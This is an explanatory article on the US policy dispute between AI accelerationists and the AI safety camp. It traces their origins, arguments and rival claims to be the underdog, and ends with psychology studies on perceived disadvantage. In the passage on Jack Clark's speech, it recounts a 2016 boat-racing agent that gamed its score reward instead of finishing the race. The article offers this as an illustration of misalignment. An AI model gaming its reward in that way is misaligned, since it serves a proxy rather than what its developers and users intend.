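# Accelerationists and the AI safety camp: who claims to be the underdog, who holds power, and who speaks up

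## The two camps and what they disagree about

Accelerationists and the AI safety camp are the two best-known sides in an argument over how fast companies should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) and how tightly governments should restrain them. The argument has run since about 2022, mainly in the United States. Accelerationists want faster development and few new legal limits, whether or not they use that name. The safety camp includes people and groups who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and who want precautions, regulation or a slower pace. Each side tends to describe itself as the weaker one, facing opponents with more money, higher office or more prestige. At other times, each dismisses the other as a fringe that has already lost, so these descriptions cannot all be right by the same measure.

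### From the Extropians to a call for a ban

The two camps share an origin. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* starts the history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who wanted technology to remove the biological and political limits on human life. (The guide discloses that Justen's employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work.) Many on the list looked forward to the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and progress accelerates out of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became a prominent voice on the list, and around 1998 he declared "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" to be the "Interim Meaning of Life".

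Within a few years Yudkowsky had lost his enthusiasm, though he still believed the forecast. In 2001 he wrote a technical plan for a "friendly" AI, but he never found a version that satisfied him. He was working on what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. Without a solution, a system more capable than its makers might pursue something else, and they might be unable to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to these risks in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog that led to LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning. Its members took human-level AI seriously long before most of the technology industry did.

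The moral philosophy came from a different group. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, first focused on extreme poverty. Some of its leading thinkers then took up longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter morally and that, because there could be so many of them, preventing human extinction should rank very high. Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect in January 2024 that, for the philosopher William MacAskill, even a small chance that AI causes extinction deserves the kind of priority people give to climate change. By 2019, Justen writes, EA's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century. The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adopted this concern gradually. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute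 in 2012, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official area for grants only in 2016.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave the safety camp a public audience, and its members made quite different demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that a pause was too little and that the world should shut the work down. That May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed the statement, which called for no particular law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on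 superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in".

### Effective accelerationism

The other camp's best-known movement began as something close to a joke. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that pokes fun at effective altruism. Jezos later admitted to being partly unserious. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the movement's doctrine that July. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

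They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter under a flow of energy rearranges itself to absorb and use more of it. From this they infer that futures in which matter captures more free energy are more probable, and they count life, intelligence, companies and capitalism as successive examples. Effective accelerationism means helping this process along, or following what they call the "will of the universe".

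The political argument could be made without the physics. Jezos and bayeslord borrow a theorem from the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They take it to mean that a society adapts faster when it runs more varied experiments, and that regulation slows adaptation by suppressing variety. They also argue that a central regulator sees only part of a chaotic system, works from a crude model of it, and can damage everything under its control if the people at the top are corrupt. They say they have no particular allegiance to biology as the carrier of intelligence, and Verdon thinks minds will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars.

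The argument is weakest where it moves from what physics favors to what people ought to want. A reader objected to this step in a comment under the notes, describing a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Fisher's theorem has a similar gap because it describes the speed of selection, not whether the winners are good for anybody else. The founders were less reckless than their slogans, however. According to The New Atlantis, both said repeatedly that they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord called "reliability engineering". They objected to using fear as the main guide.

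In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made these ideas more readable and perhaps more respectable. He kept the markets and dropped most of the thermodynamics. He argued that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, and that planners fail because the knowledge they need sits with the people closest to the buyer. He called AI a "universal problem solver" and named a long list of enemies. The manifesto reverses the e/acc notes on one point. Verdon expected intelligence to leave biology behind, while Andreessen insisted that the machinery of technology and capital serves people and "may be the most pro-human thing there is". By Justen's estimate, fewer people call themselves e/acc now than at the movement's peak in 2024, but its hostility to regulation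 persists among what Justen calls the Tech Right, the investors and officials who gathered around Donald Trump's second administration.

### Catastrophe, delay and control

Effective accelerationists generally treat the risk of extinction as negligible, and add that competing AI systems in a free market would contain it better than a government could. The safety camp thinks the risk is large enough to reorganize policy around, though its members differ widely on how large. The two sides often address different concerns. For example, Jezos and bayeslord tell "AGI alarmists" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most mental work) not to worry about unconscious "zombie" minds, because conscious ones would outcompete them. That may reassure people who want the future to contain consciousness, but it doesn't address the concern that humans might not survive.

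Andreessen argues that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, so slowing it down means more people die, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". Most of the safety camp like technology, and they can favor delay without denying that AI would save lives. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion alive. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, which equals the expected loss from a 0.75 percent chance of killing everyone. Anyone who believes that a year of preparation would cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points should, on these terms, accept the delay. A longtermist, who also counts future generations, should accept it for a far smaller cut. To oppose delay, an accelerationist therefore has to hold either that the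 whole risk is tiny or that pausing would not reduce it, for instance because a rival would carry on.

The camps also disagree about whom to trust with control. Both fear concentrated power, but in different hands. Justen finds that much of the safety camp now agrees that companies are gathering enormous power and taking no responsibility for the harm they impose on everyone else. Accelerationists worry about governments and the large companies that befriend them. Their standard charge is regulatory capture, in which a company or interest group shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by backing rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Some onlookers suspected this when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that the company wanted to work with government.

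Accelerationists have several insults for their opponents. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, and a "decel", short for decelerationist, is someone who wants to slow technology down. Studio Dirt also records "safetycel", for those who put safety first. Accelerationists apply these words loosely, both to people who want a worldwide ban and to people who want a testing requirement. Because the labels are hostile, readers can learn more from them about the speaker than about the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

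### People who fit neither camp

Many people in the dispute belong to neither side. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center works with an "AI Triad" of accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. Schneier also counts three groups in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, and separates people who worry about far-future risks from those alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes already in use.

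The oldest third party is the field of AI ethics, which grew up in the mid-2010s around research on bias in facial recognition and criminal sentencing software. One of its leading figures is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied bias at Google until a contested firing in 2020. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject both camps with a single argument. In 2023 they coined TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They hold that these ideas form one bundle, with shared founders and roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, accelerationists promise utopia and doomers threaten apocalypse, and both stories justify devoting resources to AGI while drawing attention away from people whom existing systems harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the grouping: "I've never in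 my life met a cosmist." Yudkowsky's career gives some support to the claim of shared origins, but the camps still differ in practice, because one wants superintelligence banned and the other wants it soon.

*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) makes a similar argument without the acronym, and treats the promise of a superintelligence that solves every problem as speculative hype that has come to be accepted as fact. Others doubt that ethics and safety need to be enemies. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the stereotype each group has of the other, then compares those stereotypes with the groups' real differences and similarities.

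Populists care less about AGI than about who profits. On the right, Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene distrust the technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious life. On the left, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren joined them in 2025 to oppose a federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Bannon also signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Members of the public have mostly expressed their anger through protests and votes against data centers. An interview that Qureshi recorded with the writer Jasmine Sun in June 2026 also covers two attacks, one with a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and one with shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data center.

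Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay that Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words. In a passage quoted by Unchained, Buterin complained that both camps had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Buterin's alternative, "d/acc" (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without handing more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains what goes wrong if any part is missing. Without defense, attackers keep the advantage, and eventually someone either causes a catastrophe or seizes the role of protector. Without decentralization, the central authority becomes the danger, and without acceleration, people forgo enormous benefits and whoever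 cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

Buterin concedes that the safety camp made the most compelling criticism, which is that if superintelligence is only about six years off, nobody has time to build all those defenses. He would start with legal liability for users, deployers and developers of AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One design would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that shuts the hardware down unless three international bodies sign off every week. Although Buterin calls himself an accelerationist, this restriction is more drastic than many safety advocates have asked for. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate posted by Andreessen's firm a16z, Buterin and Verdon were still arguing over whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

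The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are also divided between the camps. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Seven senior employees who had left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Some in the safety camp see Anthropic as the careful competitor, while others see it as one more company in the race. Altman endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction. Three years later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A person's employer is therefore poor evidence of their beliefs, and a company's wealth can't be neatly assigned to either camp.

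All this makes it hard to judge claims of weakness by how they sound. Which side is actually weaker, and should that be measured by money, offices held, expert opinion or public support? And how does believing they are outnumbered affect people's willingness to speak up?

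## What each camp says about the other's power

Each camp makes two kinds of claims about power: underdog claims, that the speaker's own side is the weaker one, and fringe claims, that the other side hardly matters. A few speakers have made both kinds almost at once.

### Accelerationists as underdogs

Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 is the best-known example. It opens with "We are being lied to", which Fortune (2023) called "ur-populist", and ends with a list of enemies that includes "the ivory tower". He meant credentialed experts who interfere in other people's lives and never face consequences for their mistakes. He also wrote that society had been through a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names including "existential risk" and "sustainability".

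This is an odd complaint from a man whose firm is among the largest investors in Silicon Valley, but it makes more sense as a complaint about prestige. A rich investor can fund almost any company he likes and still feel that professors, journalists and regulators decide which opinions are respectable.

A month later, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, giving accelerationists a more concrete example of the safety camp's power. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and two of its directors had ties to effective altruism. Lichtenberg (2023) quoted a post that told readers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined", and found that the feeling was widespread in Silicon Valley that weekend. David Sacks, then a venture capitalist, wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace the directors. The firing showed that a few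 people could remove the head of the most prominent AI company. But Altman returned within a week and most of the directors who had fired him left, which undercuts the episode as proof of the safety camp's power.

In December 2024 Andreessen described on the podcast *Honestly* meetings he had with Biden administration officials that May. By his account, the officials said that the government would keep AI under tight control, that two or three large companies would do the work, and that there was no point in funding startups. He said the meetings had persuaded him to endorse Donald Trump. His account rests on his own memory of private conversations, and it fits poorly with the administration's published policy. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting, for now, the models that anyone can download, which many startups build on.

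The underdog claims continued after Trump took office and accelerationists moved into the White House. Sacks became its AI and crypto "czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a senior policy adviser. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. The underdogs in this version are startups that may not exist yet, so Vance could speak for them without claiming to be an underdog himself.

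### Clark, Sacks and Anthropic in October 2025

The longest public argument over these claims began with a speech by Jack Clark at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic and led its policy work. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But people who turn on the light now, he said, find "true creatures", by which he meant AI systems that are powerful and somewhat unpredictable.

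Clark was optimistic about how far the technology would go. For a decade he had watched new abilities appear as developers used more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He was afraid because developers don't fully understand the systems they are growing. His example came from December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score. The boat never finished the race because it kept circling in the middle of the course, hitting the same high-score barrel and setting itself on fire. Clark argued that language models pose the same problem today, because developers still reward them for something that only roughly matches what people want. He added that AI systems were starting to write parts of the tools used to build the next ones.

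Clark's proposals were mild. He asked AI companies to listen to labor groups, religious leaders and others outside technology, and he invited the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned behavior. But his opponents could use two passages against him. In one, he said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool. He was presenting his side as the underdog, although investors valued the company he co-founded at $183 billion. In the other, he said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that some crisis would surely come.

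Sacks replied on X the day after Clark published the text. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

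*Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) presented the company as the victim of official hostility. Sacks denied this. In a CNBC article that Newsio (2025) republished, he pointed out that the White House had approved Anthropic's Claude for use across the government only a couple of months before, and he told the company not to "whine to the media". CNBC summarized his complaint as being that Anthropic had cast itself as a "political underdog".

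Sacks argued that Anthropic had started the fight. He said Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and that the company had hired senior Biden officials and published articles against parts of the administration's AI policy. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders disliked Trump, but it has no bearing on the charge that they wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors.

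Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman's venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president. He also restated his charge, saying the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states.

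Amodei (2025) answered Sacks on 21 October, without naming him, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, his praise for Trump's AI plan, and an advisory council that included former Trump officials. He said harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also rejected the argument that state laws would give China the lead, and said selling advanced American chips to Chinese data centers was the greater danger.

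Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the fastest-growing software company in history, with revenue up from an annual rate of $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, rather than casting it as an underdog with reason to fear the White House. A likely reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), is that AI companies that fall out with the administration risk losing government contracts and a say in the rules. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interprets the statement as an attempt to calm investors and accuses Amodei of groveling.

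The usual charge of regulatory capture is weak. The law at issue, California's SB 53, makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it spares the startups Sacks said he was defending. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi, who sides with the safety camp, added that Sacks had praised the law a week earlier as a possible model for national rules. Thezvi couldn't remember Anthropic fully endorsing any other state bill and thought it would oppose most of them.

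A milder version of the charge is more convincing. A requirement to publish safety protocols is easiest to meet for a lab that already publishes them, and talk of dangerous AI can make the companies that build it look more important. 404 Media observed that many of the industry's harshest critics agree with Sacks on the second point, though they like neither camp.

Clark's essay can't establish whether he was sincere. Keith Rabois, another technology investor, said Anthropic's leaders could show they believed what they said about safety by shutting the company down and lobbying afterwards. But people who expect others to build dangerous AI anyway may sincerely think they should keep developing AI themselves. The boat example is slightly better evidence, because Clark and Amodei wrote publicly about that failure four years before Anthropic existed. Clark therefore probably didn't invent the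 worry to suit the company, although he was already working for an AI developer then, and people can sincerely hold opinions that also make them money.

Sacks had interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the capture charge "a convenient line for the accelerationists". The charge was convenient, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

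### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks extended the charge from one company to a whole movement. He wrote that the public's distrust of AI was not genuine, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires. The phrase adapts President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and weapons makers. Eisenhower was worried about an industry's influence over government, whereas Sacks, a government official and technology investor, applied the phrase to people who wanted to restrain an industry.

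According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks was drawing on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a small circle of donors: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no grassroots. Buterin's inclusion is awkward because he calls himself an accelerationist.

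Grant records can show whether a few donors fund many groups. Sacks also needed to show that those groups had changed public opinion, and his only evidence was a poll. In China, 83 percent of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap, including how freely people can criticize a technology the government promotes. The poll also doesn't measure whether the Americans who distrust AI had encountered the donors' message.

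Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a better objection with Roytburg. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If donors had manufactured the distrust, the public should mostly fear what donors pay people to warn about. Adelstein gave no figures, but surveys can check this. He also argued that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously is no argument against it. He is right, but this doesn't answer Sacks's complaint that money had given one opinion more than its share of attention. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor according to Weiss-Blatt, said that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented dangers.

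### The safety camp as underdogs

Safety advocates also describe themselves as the underdog, a few campaigners facing the richest companies in history. In the summer of 2025, technology executives and investors launched a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The Center for AI Safety covered the launch in *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

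Fortune (2025) reported in October that Encode, a policy nonprofit with three staff that had worked on SB 53, was accusing OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, wrote that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk was funding the group, he would have answered "man I wish". But Calvin said the company was demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office and member of the public that Encode had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

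Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said the company wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group, and that subpoenas are a normal way to find out. Kwon didn't dispute that Encode was tiny, but he made an underdog claim of his own by suggesting that a much larger backer might be using it against OpenAI. Three people against a company worth $500 billion is a fair description of the parties to that subpoena, but it is misleading about the two camps, because the safety camp has billionaire donors of its own and many sympathizers at Anthropic.

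The same month, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, made both the underdog claim and something close to its opposite. In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, he said that OpenAI wanted to silence its critics and scare off other nonprofits, and that Sacks was worried because the safety movement was growing. The two statements are fairly consistent, since an opponent has more reason to intimidate a growing movement.

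Outsiders sometimes make the claim on a company's behalf. The commentator Harbath wrote that Anthropic was "the contrarian willing to speak uncomfortable truths" even when this put government contracts at risk. Amodei had cited those same contracts as proof that Anthropic and the administration got on well. Harbath chose facts that showed general readers why the company was interesting, while Amodei chose facts to reassure officials and customers.

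### Accelerationists as a fringe

In 2026 people close to the safety camp discussed at length online whether more than a handful of effective accelerationists exist. The person who started the discussion had been advising someone on whom to interview for a documentary, and had noticed that another film, *The AI Doc*, gave Beff Jezos a lot of time. Few other notable members came to mind, and they seemed to share no worldview. Some appeared to hope that AI would replace humanity, while others seemed to think it too ordinary to be dangerous. Part of the explanation offered was that journalists want someone to set against the safety camp, and e/acc supplies a colorful villain. The more typical opponent may be an employee at an AI company who has heard of the risk, finds it annoying and hasn't thought about it much.

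Some commenters agreed that e/acc had been a brief meme and was now dead. One said the large meetups they used to see in London had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. Another said the movement gave its members nothing to do except post.

Others thought this was the wrong thing to count, because anyone who believes that the danger is negligible and the benefits are large will want AI sooner. They argued that this group includes Andreessen, Sacks, Vance and probably most of Silicon Valley, and that e/acc looks small because few people need a name for a view they take for granted. A commenter who identified with the movement said much the same, and knew plenty of people on X who shared its outlook but didn't always use the label.

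Both groups can be right, because one counted people who use the label and the other counted people who hold the opinion. Justen's estimate that the label peaked in 2024 supports the first group. Nobody in the discussion had numbers to support the second. People who spend their time among safety advocates are also badly placed to estimate how many engineers and investors disagree with them.

In his October 2025 statement, Amodei portrayed the accelerationists' position as politically fringe. He pointed out that the Senate had rejected their main legislative goal that year, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1. But the vote understates support for the ban, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

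### The safety camp as a fringe

Accelerationists have announced several times that the doomers have lost. In August 2025, Sacks declared that the doomers' predictions had failed (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). They had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its competitors far behind and soon becomes superintelligent. Sacks argued that several companies' best models had instead reached about the same level. This is a fair point against anyone who had predicted a runaway leader by 2025, but a much weaker one against people who think the danger comes later, or who fear several superintelligent systems as much as one. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, later reported that a new frontier model was leading Sacks's fellow officials to reconsider their view that the fears were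 overblown.

Krishnan went further during the quarrel over Clark's speech. According to Nolan, he thought the safety lobby had been allied with the left and was now angry about losing its influence and credibility. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Krishnan asked safety organizations how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, and why Open Philanthropy and similar donors paid for most forecasts of AI progress. He suspected that organizations with so little internal disagreement would filter out evidence they didn't like.

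The blogger thezvi replied that people who consider the danger small have little reason to take such a job, and that hardly anyone else will pay for the forecasts. This explains how the groups became so uniform, but it doesn't remove Krishnan's worry, because a group can become one-sided for innocent reasons and still misjudge evidence. The blogger partly accepted this, saying the criticism had some force for forecasting and advocacy but less for technical research.

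In the same exchange, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI risk, conceded that the safety camp had lobbied and been influential, especially under Biden, and that some people might say it had been too influential. He said its members were afraid that humanity was heading for disaster, and denied that they were upset about losing power. People in this dispute seldom admit to having had power, and such an admission deserves more weight than another claim of weakness because it hurts the speaker's own side.

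### When speakers switch

In August 2025, Sacks said the doomers had been proved wrong, but by November he was saying they had turned the American public against AI. Bove (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make the United States lose its race with China.

When Sacks said that the predictions had failed, he was attacking his opponents' judgment and giving listeners a reason to ignore them. His talk of regulatory capture and donors' money attacked their motives and gave his own side a reason to fight. The fringe claim is easier to make after good news. Sacks made his in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found a smaller step than they had expected. The underdog claim is more useful after a defeat, because it explains the defeat without conceding that the other side had better arguments. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture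 about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53. However, a few well-known posts can't establish a rule, and Steinhauser said that his movement was both bullied and growing without a recent win or loss to prompt him.

The claims contradict each other only if they concern the same people, the same kind of power, and the same place and time, although switching between them looks dishonest. Sacks's claims are consistent, because a mistaken prediction can still frighten a lot of people. Krishnan's come closer to contradicting each other. While he was describing a lobby that had lost its influence, he also attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Both claims can still be true, because a movement can keep allies in Sacramento after losing its influence in the White House.

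The safety camp's claims that e/acc is tiny and that it is powerful can also both be true. A movement can have very few members while people who share its policy views hold key posts, and a small group in the right offices may matter more than a large one outside them. The claims become confusing when a speaker uses "accelerationists" for both groups, meaning a handful of trolls in one sentence and the people who write federal policy in the next.

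The camps' claims can be consistent with each other and still all be false, and a loud complaint of weakness is no better evidence than a quiet one. The claims show what each camp's members want others to believe about power, but finding out who has it takes records of spending, appointments and votes.

The main figures' positions had changed little by August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote a long post on X defending Anthropic's approach to regulation after the investor Gavin Baker criticized it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses and are notorious for their queues.

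Officials had meanwhile combined the two claims in a much more serious dispute. Earlier that year the administration labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that the government considers unsafe to rely on. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump called Anthropic's people "leftwing nut jobs" who were trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon, and that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a congressional hearing that Amodei was "an ideological lunatic". In this account Anthropic's leaders were too foolish to take seriously, yet strong enough to pressure the US military. Both could be true if the Pentagon had come to depend on a company whose leaders it thought unreasonable. But only the government had the power to impose such a label on the other side.

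## Why both sides can sincerely feel weaker

Two opposing sides can both feel that they are losing. In January 2024, 83 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats (including independents who lean toward either party) told the Pew Research Center that their side had been losing more often than winning on the issues that mattered to them. *Stark partisan divide in who thinks their side is winning and losing* (Van Green, 2026) reported that Americans as a whole have been more likely to say their side was losing than winning every time Pew has asked since 2016.

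People in the AI dispute may mean it when they call themselves underdogs, even when their opponents find the idea absurd. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that could produce this feeling. They studied sports fans, students, voters, and Israelis and Arabs. None of the experiments concerned AI, so applying their findings to accelerationists and the safety camp is an inference.

### Obstacles are easier to remember than help

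People notice their obstacles more than their advantages because they have to pay attention to an obstacle to get past it. The psychologists Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich named this the "headwinds/tailwinds asymmetry" in 2016. A cyclist, for example, thinks constantly about a headwind but soon forgets a tailwind. In seven studies, they found that Democrats and Republicans each thought the electoral map worked against them, and that football fans paid more attention to the hard games on their team's schedule. Academics thought that journal reviewers and tenure committees treated their own subfield more harshly than others. Davidai and Gilovich concluded that hardships come to mind more easily, and that people weren't simply making excuses for themselves.

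Such beliefs are hard to disprove because nobody knows exactly how fair an electoral map or a tenure committee is. Hansson, Persson and colleagues (2021), in *Losing sense of fairness*, avoided this problem by running a contest they knew was even. They paired 444 people online and gave each player 24 tables of zeros and ones. Players only had to click "OK" for half the tables, but had to count the zeros within 30 seconds for the other half. After the players learned who had won, the experimenters told some that both players had faced the same number of hard tables, and asked the rest to guess the split.

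Losers guessed that they had faced 54.4 percent of the hard tables, when the true figure was 50 percent. Winners guessed 51.7 percent, barely distinguishable from the true figure. A pilot study with 95 people gave similar results. Hansson and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a lucky result, but Davidai co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check on his earlier work.

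The experimenters then let losers take up to 20 tokens of the winner's prize. Losers who had to guess whether the contest was even took 14.9 tokens on average, against 12.8 for losers who knew it was. Similarly, Gilovich told Milkman in *What we overlook when pursuing our goals and why it matters* that noticing hardships more than help "can easily feed resentment and entitlement". But the losers who thought the contest was most tilted didn't take significantly more than other losers, so the belief itself may not have made people greedier.

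If the asymmetry applies to the AI dispute, each camp should find its opponents' advantages easier to recall than its own. Accelerationists would think of the safety camp's billionaire donors and the rules it has won in California, while safety advocates would think of the industry's super PAC and its allies in the White House. Each camp should also feel more like the underdog after a defeat. A fair test would be to ask members of both camps to list each side's advantages. If they listed as many of their own as of their opponents', the asymmetry would be a poor explanation. Public statements can't settle the question, because speakers choose facts to suit their audience.

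An error of four percentage points might tip a close judgment about who is ahead, but it couldn't make a side with ten times its opponent's money feel poor. The error could be larger in a dispute that has gone on for years and involves people's careers, but a 15-minute counting game can't show whether it is.

### Both sides see the news as hostile

People in the dispute learn about the balance of power partly from the press, and partisans are poor judges of which side the press favors. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut in September 1982. Lebanese militiamen had entered the camps after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and the coverage dealt mainly with how much responsibility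 Israel bore. Of the students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed in their feelings.

The students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), with 5 as fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students gave it 6.7. The pro-Arab students also thought that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favorable and 26 percent unfavorable, while the pro-Israeli students thought that 16 percent were favorable and 57 percent unfavorable.

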